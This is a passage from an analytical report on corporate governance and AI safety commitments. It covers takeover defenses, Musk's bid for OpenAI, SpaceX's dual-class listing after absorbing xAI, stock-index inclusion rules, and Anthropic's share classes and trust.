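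Air Products withdrew its offer the same day. In November 2015, the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, about twice the rejected price. The American stock market had risen by a little over half during the same period. The directors had been right about the value, but this one case does not outweigh the average losses that Bebchuk and colleagues found.

### Can a mission justify a pill?

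Airgas's directors won because they argued that the price was too low. If the offer had been much higher, they would have had little basis for refusing it. An AI company's board might want to refuse even a very generous offer because the buyer would stop testing the company's models, and that refusal would be much harder to defend under Delaware law.

Chandler had ruled on a similar question in September 2010, in *eBay v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and eBay owned a little over a quarter of it. The two men adopted a pill partly to stop eBay from taking control after their deaths and changing craigslist's culture of public service. Chandler canceled the pill. He accepted that they sincerely opposed running craigslist for profit, but ruled that directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot use a pill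 to protect a purpose unrelated to the company's value for stockholders.

A board can get around this by arguing that the mission makes the company more valuable, and a court would probably respect that judgment if the directors had good evidence for it. But the argument covers only commitments that add at least as much value as they cost, and it weakens as the bidder raises the price.

The directors of a public benefit corporation have a better case for refusing a bid, because they could probably cite the public benefit in its charter. They could perhaps also cite it as a reason to accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. The law lets them give safety a good deal of weight but does not require them to put it first.

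### Twitter: a pill that lasted ten days

Elon Musk already owned more than 9% of Twitter when he offered $54.20 a share in April 2022, valuing the company at $43 billion. He called the offer "best and final" (Fortune, 2022), and Twitter's board adopted a poison pill the next day. Twitter also had a staggered board, so Musk could not have won a majority of the seats before the 2023 annual meeting.

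Twitter's board did not use that time. Musk announced $46.5 billion of financing on April 21, and on April 25 the directors unanimously agreed to sell at his original price, 38% above the stock's price before he revealed his stake. No rival bidder had appeared. The pill stopped Musk from quietly buying control on the market and gave the board a few days to consider his offer, but it did not raise the price.

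Technology stocks then fell, and Musk tried to back out in July. Twitter's board sued to make him complete the purchase, which would pay shareholders far more than their shares were otherwise likely to fetch. But it would also put the company under a buyer who had openly promised to loosen its moderation rules. The merger agreement protected employees' pay and benefits for a year but did not require Musk to keep any moderation policy.

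Musk completed the purchase on October 27, 2022, dismissed the top executives and became the sole director. He laid off about half the staff within days. In November, Twitter stopped enforcing its policy against misleading claims about COVID-19 and began restoring suspended accounts. In December it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers on issues such as harassment and child exploitation. The following May it left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that the number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by about 80%.

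Some rules survived, and Musk's supporters saw the changes as an end to censorship. Whether or not they were right, the policies Twitter had developed over years depended entirely on who controlled the company, and its new owner could discard them within weeks.

Super-voting shares might not have prevented Musk's purchase of Twitter, which had a single class of stock. Jack Dorsey, the company's co-founder and former chief executive, welcomed the sale and called Musk "the singular solution I trust". If Dorsey had held a majority of the votes, he would presumably have approved it.

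### The bid for OpenAI

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, later started its rival xAI, and was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring. He said the bid would return OpenAI to its original focus on openness and safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, jokingly offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of Musk's bid.

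The nonprofit's board unanimously rejected the bid on February 14. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and described the bid as an attempt to disrupt a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the offer was not in the best interests of its mission.

OpenAI's board had a stronger defense than any available to Airgas or Twitter. It needed no poison pill because a nonprofit has no shareholders, so Musk could not make a tender offer or run a proxy contest. The directors also owed their duty to a charitable purpose, not a share price, so they could refuse his bid on grounds that Chandler had rejected in the craigslist case.

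The bid still complicated OpenAI's plan, announced in December 2024, to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and have the nonprofit give up control in return for shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, would want to know whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price, and Musk had now put a figure on what it owned. He told a court he would withdraw the bid if the board kept the charity's mission and stopped the conversion.

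The plan would also have removed the protection that had just stopped Musk's bid, because a company with ordinary voting shares is open to a hostile bid. A few days after the refusal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would let the nonprofit's directors overrule other investors and block an unwanted takeover.

If the nonprofit held these rights through its own class of stock, a bidder could buy every other share and still need the nonprofit's agreement. This has advantages over a pill because the company's own board could not cancel it, and the nonprofit would have a duty to the mission instead of to shareholders. In OpenAI's eventual restructuring, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

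The board's refusal of Musk's bid does not prove that it put safety first. Altman had personal reasons to oppose the bid, since he sat on the board and ran the business that Musk, a competitor, wanted to take over. Nonprofit directors, like corporate ones, may resist a takeover to keep their positions, which is the concern behind the *Unocal* test. But nonprofits have no shareholders who can challenge the directors in court, so supervision falls mostly to the attorneys general.

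### What these defenses can protect

If the directors want to resist a hostile bid, a poison pill and an effective staggered board can usually hold off the bidder for at least a year, and can defeat the bid entirely, as they did at Airgas. They are less certain protection than a founder's voting majority, because a patient bidder can in principle win control of the board over two elections.

Poison pills and staggered boards give only partial protection from shareholder pressure. A pill limits how much stock a dissatisfied investor can buy, and a staggered board limits the investor to about a third of the seats each year. But neither stops investors from selling their shares or electing a minority of directors who argue for faster releases. Directors who own little stock and expect to face reelection soon may give in to this pressure long before they lose their majority.

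Poison pills and staggered boards can do better than super-voting shares when a founder dies or leaves, because they belong to the company and remain in place. Airgas's defenses held even after its founder, Peter McCausland, lost his board seat in an election. A pill adds little while founders hold a majority of the votes, but both defenses could serve as a second barrier if the founders lose control. Anthropic later adopted a staggered board alongside its founders' extra votes.

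None of these defenses helps if the directors change their minds. Twitter's board set aside its pill after ten days because it decided the price was good enough. Directors can also abandon a safety policy while keeping every takeover defense in place. Because of the staggered board, shareholders who wanted the policy back would then have to win two annual elections, the same number a hostile bidder would need to remove it.

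Courts applying the *Unocal* test consider whether directors responded reasonably to a threat, not whether the company kept a promise to the public. Takeover defenses therefore give directors time and discretion, but they help protect a safety commitment only if the directors choose to use them for that purpose.

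## SpaceX: a frontier AI developer listed under one man's control

In March 2025, Musk merged Twitter, which he had renamed X, into his AI developer xAI. In February 2026 he merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, and in June SpaceX sold shares to the public. Its new shareholders own part of a frontier AI developer, but they have less influence over it than shareholders have at Alphabet or Meta.

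### The merger and the offering

Musk controlled xAI, X and SpaceX, so he was on both sides of each merger. SpaceX gained Grok, xAI's family of language models, and data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi with about a gigawatt of computing power, but it also took on heavy losses. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put the combined company's net loss at $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic, a rival, is one of its large customers, with a contract to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

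SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on June 12 at $135 a share, selling 638.9 million shares and raising a record of about $85.7 billion. The public bought Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk and a few early holders kept Class B shares with ten votes each. The new investors therefore bought just under 5% of the company and about 1% of the votes. The charter also authorizes ten billion Class C shares with no votes, which SpaceX could issue later without diluting anyone's control.

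### Why reports of Musk's votes differ

Press reports put Musk's share of the votes at 82% to 85%. These figures all trace to SpaceX's preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which counts his shares in different ways.

| Musk's votes | Date | His options on 350 million Class B shares |
|---|---|---|
| 85.1% | Before the offering | Counted |
| 84.4% | After the offering | Counted |
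| 82.4% | After the offering | Not counted |

The 82.4% figure is the best guide to his voting power when the company listed. *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (Orthogonal.info, 2026) reports that the final prospectus gives the same figure.

The share counts behind that figure imply that Musk owned about 46.4% of the stock after the offering. Reuters put his stake at 48.4% on June 30, apparently counting the options. His holding includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can already vote but has not yet earned. To keep most of them, he reportedly has to raise SpaceX's value to $7.5 trillion and establish a colony of a million people on Mars. The widely reported figure of 42.5% for his stake before the offering probably excludes these shares.

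If Musk's 42.5% stake were all in ten-vote shares and everyone else had one vote per share, he would have 88.1% of the votes. With a 46.4% stake, he would have 89.6%. He has less because 849 million of his shares are Class A, which lowers his share of the votes by 1.3 percentage points, and because other early holders have about 477 million Class B shares, which lowers it by another 5.9.

Musk's share of the votes is 1.8 times his share of the stock, compared with 4.5 times for Zuckerberg. By that measure, his incentives are closer to ordinary shareholders' than those of any other founder discussed so far. SpaceX differs from the other companies in the rules around the votes.

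### What each provision blocks

Only a majority of SpaceX's Class B votes, counted separately, can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He holds more than nine tenths of the Class B shares, so nobody can remove him without his consent. Even if every other director concluded that he was ignoring safety test results, they could not dismiss him.

Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk could therefore keep control of the board after losing his majority of the overall vote. If he sold all his Class A shares and most of his Class B shares, keeping slightly more Class B than the other holders have now, he would own about 3.6% of the company and have 22% of the votes, but would still choose most of the board. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg would no longer be certain to control the board once he fell below half the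 votes.

SpaceX's charter has no sunset clause. Class B shares normally become Class A when their owner sells them. However, they keep their ten votes each when transferred to family members, trusts or some nonprofits, or for estate planning. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities the charter permits. His heirs could therefore inherit control and go on electing most of the directors.

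SpaceX also uses Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies. Its audit committee reviews deals between SpaceX and its insiders, but executives' pay counts as approved in advance under the policy for those deals.

Texas law adds more barriers. SpaceX moved its incorporation there from Delaware in 2024, and its bylaws adopt an optional Texas rule on shareholder proposals. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder or group must have held at least $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months, and must solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power. The rule doesn't apply to director nominations. NorthStar could submit its proposal at Meta every year even though it knew it would lose, but at SpaceX it would have to ask Musk for his votes each time to meet the 67% requirement.

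The bylaws also bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they own 3% of its shares. Such suits, called derivative suits, are the usual way to challenge directors who have harmed the company. At the offering price, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but few combinations of outside investors could come close. Shareholders who reached it would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, and the careless release of a dangerous model might well involve none of these.

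Shareholders who have lost money themselves face a different obstacle, because the bylaws send most of their disputes to the Texas Business Court, a specialist state court. If a court refuses to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston. Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk's control and curbs shareholder rights* overstates the rule by calling arbitration the only path. But claims under federal securities law will probably go to arbitration, because state courts cannot hear many of them.

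In either forum, shareholders give up jury trials and cannot bring a class action unless SpaceX agrees. A class action lets many small investors share the cost of one case. Without it, someone who lost $5,000 because SpaceX had misdescribed a model's safety tests would have to pay for a case alone, which few people would do. If shareholders bring more than three similar claims to arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait. Private arbitration also reveals less to the public than a trial. The lawsuit over Facebook's non-voting stock, for example, exposed a director's texts to Zuckerberg.

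The SEC dropped its long-standing objection to such clauses in 2025. A small company, Zion Oil & Gas, adopted one that December, according to Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before*. SpaceX was the first company to use one in a major public offering, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). SpaceX concedes in its prospectus that a court might refuse to enforce the clause.

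### The dispute over the offering

On May 13, a month before the listing, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City wrote to SpaceX with the head of CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees. The three officials are responsible for more than $1 trillion of public pension money. Working from press reports, they called the plan more favorable to management than any that a company of SpaceX's size had brought to the American stock market (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*).

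They made six demands:

- one vote per share, or a sunset within seven years
- no rule that lets a chief executive or chair veto their own removal
- a mostly independent board with independent committees and a separate chair
- no compulsory arbitration
- no 3% threshold for derivative suits
- approval of deals with Musk's other companies by independent directors and by a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders

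The last demand was partly about xAI, which SpaceX had bought with stock in a deal that reportedly valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion. At the time, SpaceX had no public shareholders or independent committee of the usual kind to examine the terms.

SpaceX's June filing kept the ten-vote shares, the removal rule, the arbitration clause and the 3% threshold. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to Musk's control on June 9. Two days later, another coalition asked for a single class of voting stock or at least a sunset, according to the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller joins coalition urging SpaceX to strengthen governance ahead of IPO* (2026).

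The pension officials wanted to protect retirement savings, and none of their six demands concerned how SpaceX tests or releases AI models. A board that met every demand could more easily stop Musk from dropping a safety commitment, but also from keeping one that cost too much.

Bebchuk and Kastiel published two articles against the structure. The first, from May, applied their general argument about controllers with small stakes. They calculated that Musk could keep a majority of the votes with about 9.1% of the stock if the other Class B holders gave up their extra votes, as SoftwareSeni's *What SpaceX public shareholders actually get and why institutional investors objected* reports. He would need about 12% if those holders kept their extra votes.

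The second article, *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026), was for investors who trust Musk's judgment. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that these investors may believe he is the best person to increase SpaceX's value, but that this doesn't mean he will share it fairly. He could arrange deals that favor his other companies, buy SpaceX's assets cheaply, or award himself enormous pay. They also warn that he could cash out while keeping control, and that control could later pass to heirs or trustees whom investors have had no chance to judge.

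They say that the charter leaves Musk free to take any business opportunity offered to SpaceX. The prospectus describes a slightly narrower freedom, since SpaceX keeps its claim to opportunities that reach a director or officer "expressly and solely" in that role. But Musk runs several companies, so he could often argue that an offer had reached him in more than one capacity.

Their argument also applies to safety, because someone who trusts Musk to be careful with AI may have no reason to trust the next person who holds his shares.

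Sonnenfeld and Tian defend strong controllers and accuse critics of ignoring what exceptional individuals achieve. Musk's large stake supports their case, because he loses about $46 of every $100 that SpaceX wastes. Their argument that controllers keep hired managers in check applies less here, since Musk is SpaceX's chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about controllers with small stakes applies mostly to the future, because Musk agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the prospectus.

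SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda replied that securities law requires a company to disclose its share structure but neither permits nor forbids unequal votes, and that investors who dislike the arrangement can decline to buy (Governance Intelligence, *The week in GRC*, 2026). *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance* (Chatman, 2026) describes the offering as a test of investors' right to knowingly make a bad bargain.

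This is a good answer to an investor who picks individual stocks, but a weaker one to a pension fund that tracks an index. It does not help people outside the company, because someone harmed by an AI model never agreed to the bargain and cannot avoid the harm by refusing to buy the stock.

### What xAI had promised

xAI began with a legal commitment that it later gave up. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, whose directors must consider its effects on society. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had ended this status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The status was therefore gone well before either merger, and xAI is now a limited liability company inside SpaceX.

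xAI made its main safety commitments that same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul. It was one of 16 companies that promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The promises were voluntary.

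xAI published a draft on time, but the draft covered only future models. It said a revised version would follow within three months and missed that deadline. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized. The finished framework appeared in August, along with a report on Grok 4. One of its conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A model could lie very often and still pass.

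xAI also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, though it declined to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright.

In its prospectus, SpaceX gives Grok a different mission, "truth-seeking", which it defines as a relentless pursuit of what is objectively true, based on evidence and logic. It also promotes Grok's "minimally censored" answers. Musk regards truth-seeking as a way to make AI safe. When he introduced xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because it would find people interesting.

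If he is right, pursuing the mission would also make Grok safer. But many AI researchers would doubt that curiosity about people is enough to make a powerful system protect them. The idea also doesn't specify which tests to run or when to withhold a model, so it would be hard to show that SpaceX had broken its promise. In the prospectus's summary of the charter, none of Musk's powers depend on how SpaceX tests or releases AI.

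### Who could hold Musk to it

Governments have more power here than shareholders do. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes its own framework and can revise it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in many cases. On SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, that would be about $560 million.

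Outside pressure had already changed Grok shortly before the merger with SpaceX. In January 2026, users were generating sexualized images of real people with it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, authorities in Britain and California opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature within weeks. Musk's control of the company did not protect him from regulators, but they were responding to visible harm, which is easier to act on than a skipped safety test.

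SpaceX is almost completely protected against a hostile takeover. A bidder who bought every share Musk does not own would have only 11.7% of the votes, because the other holders' Class B shares would lose their extra votes when sold. Class B holders must also separately approve certain mergers. A careless buyer could therefore acquire Grok only if Musk agreed to sell.

Shareholders have almost no formal means of pressing SpaceX, whether they want faster releases, higher profits or more caution. Proposals about AI and children's safety failed at Alphabet and Meta, but the boards had to respond publicly, and the votes showed how much support the proposals had. SpaceX's rules could prevent such votes. Investors can still sell their shares, and SpaceX may need to raise more money from them if its AI spending continues to exceed its income. That pressure mostly favors revenue, so it is more likely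 to weaken a safety commitment than to strengthen one.

Musk is 55, and he decides when he leaves. If he dies, his family or trustees could take over his votes and the power to choose most of the board. They would not inherit any duty to keep the promises xAI made in Seoul or to follow Musk's ideas about truth-seeking.

Musk has already changed course on AI once. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. That July, he said he would still pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was not realistic, so he would try to build the technology well. That may have been a reasonable response to competition. He might also decide that a test that delays the next version of Grok is not realistic, and no director or shareholder at SpaceX could overrule him.

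## Index-inclusion rules and companies with unequal votes

An investor who dislikes Musk's control of SpaceX can refuse to buy the stock, but an index fund generally cannot. A stock index is a list of companies, usually weighted by market value, that an index provider compiles under published rules. A fund that tracks the index promises its investors the same return, so it has to buy each stock the provider adds and hold it until the provider removes it. Some large investors have therefore pressed providers to exclude companies with unequal votes.

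### What a place in an index is worth

Investors benchmark about $12.2 trillion to the Russell US indexes, according to the index provider FTSE Russell (2026). That figure probably includes managers who compare their results with an index but don't have to buy its stocks. Products with more than $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100, which covers 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

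Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, the bank Berenberg estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of its stock in the first month. Intropic put the purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the offering. Both estimates appear in Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

If index providers exclude a company because its shares carry unequal votes, it has to find other buyers, who may pay less. If it wants to raise $20 billion and its shares sell for $95 instead of $100, it has to issue about 210 million shares instead of 200 million. The extra shares dilute everyone's stake, including the founder's.

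Exclusion from an index may cost a company little. The finance researchers Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that stocks joining the S&P 500 gained an average of 7.4% in the 1990s but less than 1% in the 2010s. Being excluded from every major index would presumably cost more than being excluded from one.

### The response to Snap

In March 2017, Snap sold non-voting shares to the public. The Council of Institutional Investors and others then asked the main index providers to bar such shares because index funds would otherwise have to buy them, according to *Snap decision* by the law firm Davis Polk. Three providers responded in different ways.

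S&P Dow Jones Indices (2017) adopted the strictest rule. From July 31, 2017, it stopped adding companies with more than one class of shares to the S&P Composite 1500, which combines the S&P 500 with two indexes of smaller companies. It kept existing members, including Alphabet and Facebook. The rule did not apply to the S&P Total Market Index, which covers nearly all listed American companies. According to ETF Trends, the provider explained that companies with several share classes tend to "treat different shareholder classes unequally with respect to voting rights".

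*Snap Decision* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, pointed out that the bar applied regardless of how many votes the public held. It could also exclude companies with an "Up-C" structure, even if every owner's votes matched their economic stake. In an Up-C, the original owners keep their economic stake in a subsidiary and hold a separate class of the parent's stock that carries only votes.

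S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) began consulting investors in late 2022 and made companies with several share classes eligible again on April 17, 2023, less than six years after excluding them. The old exclusion had been more restrictive than other index providers' rules, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility* (2023).

FTSE Russell set a minimum for public voting power instead of banning companies with unequal votes. Under a rule in force since September 2017, unrestricted shareholders, broadly the investing public and not insiders, must hold at least 5% of a newly listed company's votes. The original proposal would have given existing members until 2022 to comply, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2017). Snap cannot meet the 5% minimum with its present structure because its public shares carry no votes.

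In November 2017 MSCI, whose indexes many international funds track, temporarily stopped adding companies with unequal votes to two broad indexes, the Texas pension association TEXPERS (2017) reported. MSCI then proposed to admit these companies but reduce their weights to reflect the public's voting power. In October 2018 it dropped the proposal, resumed adding these companies, and offered separate indexes for investors who wanted voting rights to count.

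### The 2026 rules for very large listings

In early 2026, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were all preparing to list, and their size led index providers to reconsider their rules. Most of the changes concerned a company's age, its profits and its free float, the part of its stock that ordinary investors can trade. Free float is small after most listings because insiders and early investors usually agree not to sell for several months, an arrangement called a lock-up.

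Nasdaq changed its rules the most. The Nasdaq-100 had typically required more than three months of trading, according to the law firm Ashurst, and a free float of at least 10%. Since May 1, 2026, a newly listed company can enter sooner if its full market value would place it among the 40 largest members. According to the *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026), Nasdaq ranks the company at the end of its seventh trading day and typically adds it after 15.

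Nasdaq also abolished the minimum float (Invesco, *An evolving index for an evolving market*), but it limits the weight of low-float companies to three times their float (Nasdaq, *2026 NDX Changes FAQ*, 2026). A company worth $1.5 trillion with 5% of its stock in public hands can therefore count as a $225 billion company, compared with $75 billion in the Russell indexes, which use the float alone. In its summary of responses, Nasdaq (2026) acknowledged some investors' objection that fast entry might direct index funds' money into "unproven or overvalued securities".

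FTSE Russell adopted its own fast-entry rule on May 26. Under FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026), a company joins the Russell indexes after its fifth trading day if its shares available to investors are worth more than all the shares of the 500th-largest company in the indexes. No offering in the previous five years would have qualified.

FTSE Russell had also asked whether to relax its 5% minimums for votes and float for the largest companies, but found too little support. Some respondents valued the voting rule as a strength of the indexes, and others didn't want an exception for large companies, according to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026). FTSE Russell kept both minimums but now lets a company that falls short because of lock-ups enter at once if enough of them expire within 12 months of its inclusion.

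S&P considered similar exceptions but rejected them for its main index. In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed cutting the S&P 500's waiting period from 12 months to six and exempting companies as large as the market's 100 biggest from its profit and float tests. On June 4, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) announced that it would keep all three requirements, reasoning that size alone should not justify an exception.

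It did ease the float test for its total-market indexes. A company with a float below 10% can now enter if that float is worth at least a tenth as much as the market's 100th-largest company. That threshold would have been about $11 billion at the end of 2025. The change took effect on June 8, four days before SpaceX listed.

| Index | Minimum public votes | Minimum wait | Minimum float | Profit test |
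|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | None since 2023 | 12 months | 10% | Profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four combined |
| S&P Total Market Index | None | Fast track, with five business days' notice | 10%, or about $11 billion | None |
| Russell 1000 | 5%, with a 12-month grace period for lock-ups | Five trading days for the largest companies | 5%, with the same grace period | None |
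| Nasdaq-100 | None | 15 trading days for the largest companies | None, but a limit on weight | None |

The tests S&P applied to SpaceX in its June decision would also have delayed a company of the same size with one vote per share, so the decision was not a judgment on Musk's control.

### SpaceX and Anthropic in December 2026

SpaceX entered two of the three best-known indexes within a month of listing. On its first day of trading, FTSE Russell announced that SpaceX would join the Russell 1000 after the market closed on June 26, two weeks after the listing (Asianet Newsable, 2026). SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 less than a month after its debut, according to Business Standard.

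The offering put just under 5% of SpaceX's stock and about 1% of its votes in public hands, so the company needed FTSE Russell's grace period for both minimums. Very few more shares would have to be in public hands to pass the float test. The voting test is harder to pass because the ten-vote shares carry most of the votes. Based on the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus, the public would need to hold roughly 3.2 billion one-vote shares to pass it, about half of those that Musk does not own. FTSE Russell expected SpaceX to meet both tests as its lock-ups expired.

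SpaceX cannot join the S&P 500 until at least June 2027. It would then also have to pass the profit test, and it was still making heavy losses in early 2026.

Anthropic began trading on November 19. Nasdaq announced on December 3 that the company would join the Nasdaq-100 before trading opens on December 21, as MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported. Funds tracking that index may buy about $6 billion of the stock, including $4.5 billion through Invesco QQQ. According to an FTSE Russell notice, Anthropic could join the Russell 1000 on December 11 if it qualified. It cannot enter the S&P 500 before November 2027.

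### Whether exclusion changes what founders do

There is little sign that S&P's bar persuaded American founders to give up their extra votes. Snap kept its structure, and its founders' control grew. Pinterest and Airbnb listed while the bar was in force, and their founders' shares carried 20 votes each. Airbnb joined the S&P 500 in September 2023, five months after S&P lifted the bar, and its founders still had their extra votes.

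Facebook dropped its plan for non-voting stock two months after S&P announced its bar on adding companies with unequal votes. The shareholders' lawsuit explains the decision much better than the bar does, because S&P had let existing index members, including Facebook, stay.

A British case offers more support for exclusion. In October 2021, Matthew Moulding, founder of the online retailer THG, said he would give up a special share that let him block a takeover. Giving it up would help THG move to the type of London listing that the main FTSE indexes for British companies then required. But THG's share price had just collapsed, and Moulding also needed to win back investors who were unhappy with how he ran the company.

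FTSE Russell's minimum may have had a modest effect. Few large companies have copied Snap by selling only non-voting shares, and SpaceX sold shares with one vote each even though its charter also authorizes non-voting stock. Founders may have had other reasons for selling voting shares, and the rule requires them to give up little control. A founder with 90% of the votes satisfies it as long as the public holds another 5%.

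Founders' incentives may explain why stronger effects are rare. Suppose a founder owns 15% of a company worth $100 billion. If exclusion lowers the company's value by 1%, the founder loses $150 million. A 7.4% fall, equal to the average gain on entry in the 1990s, would cost the founder $1.1 billion. A founder who values control at $2 billion would keep it in both cases. Exclusion is more likely to sway founders who care little about control, who are probably not the ones investors worry about.

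Index providers also have commercial reasons to admit large companies. If a provider leaves out a trillion-dollar company, its index's returns can diverge from the market's, and fund managers may switch to a competitor's index. Nasdaq has another reason because it also runs the exchange, and MarketWatch notes that some companies have moved their listings there for the prospect of joining the Nasdaq-100. A rule on voting rights would work better if every provider adopted it, but the three that responded to Snap never agreed on a common rule.

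### Should an index judge governance at all?

Many investors think index providers shouldn't use inclusion rules to push companies toward equal votes. An index fund is supposed to give savers the return of the market. Excluding a successful company deprives them of its gains without necessarily changing how it is run. Yoshimoto and McCarthy's *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell* describes FTSE Russell's goal as reflecting "the US equity market as it is". BlackRock, the largest manager of index funds, told MSCI in 2018 that it supported equal votes but that policymakers, not index providers, should set standards for corporate governance.

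This is a strong argument against using a broad index to punish companies. But it assumes that policymakers will act, and in the United States they have left the matter to companies and investors, which doesn't help a fund that has to hold the stock.

Every index depends on judgments about which companies to include. Yoshimoto and McCarthy concede that questions such as the minimum float and minimum voting rights “don’t have right or wrong answers”. S&P already excludes new or unprofitable companies from the S&P 500, so a voting rule would be the same kind of judgment. The better objection to such a rule is that it has achieved little.

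### Unequal votes held for a safety mission

The voting rules consider how many votes the public has, not who holds the rest or why. Suppose an AI company gave 96% of its votes to a nonprofit with a legal duty to keep its models safe. FTSE Russell would presumably count the nonprofit as a restricted holder and exclude the company, even though SpaceX can qualify without any such safeguard.

S&P's old ban was even less suited to protecting a mission. As written, it would have excluded any new company that gave an outside body its own class of stock to guard a safety commitment, even if that class could elect only one director.

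An index provider could instead ask what the extra votes are for, but it would then have to judge whether a company's safety tests were genuine. Providers have little expertise in judging such tests and prefer rules that anyone can check from public filings. A simpler rule could admit a company only if someone independent of its controllers had to approve changes to its safety commitments. Founders might respond by creating a nominally independent body that always agreed with them.

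The S&P 500's profit test can also affect safety, because it gives a company near the threshold a reason to release a lucrative model before the end of a quarter, although a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore that incentive. Index funds don't sell when a company delays a product for more testing, so their holdings slightly reduce the market's pressure on a cautious founder, but they also don't sell when a founder cancels the tests.

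## Anthropic: founder votes and a trust in one listed company

The founders of Google, Meta and SpaceX can abandon a safety commitment without anyone else's consent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with divided control. Its founders hold a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes, but a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board.

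The founders' extra votes are new, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which reported that the company wanted to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). As examples of revenue it has already given up for its priorities, the company cites limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at cybersecurity, and choosing not to build image and video generators.

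Anthropic made both decisions while its founders had no extra votes, so the decisions are weak evidence that the founders needed them. The better argument for extra votes is that the shareholders have changed. Private investors could choose Anthropic knowing what it stood for, while many public shareholders will own it only because an index fund bought it.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy one.

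| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
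| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest business partners from voting. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought about $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable giving. Class N shares generally become Class A shares, which have full voting rights, when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

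### Who elects the seven directors

The Class F and Class A shares together elect three directors, and the trust elects four. The table shows the board that Anthropic planned to have after the listing. The names come from Reuters and from *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Before the listing, investors with preferred stock elected the third director, Yasmin Razavi.

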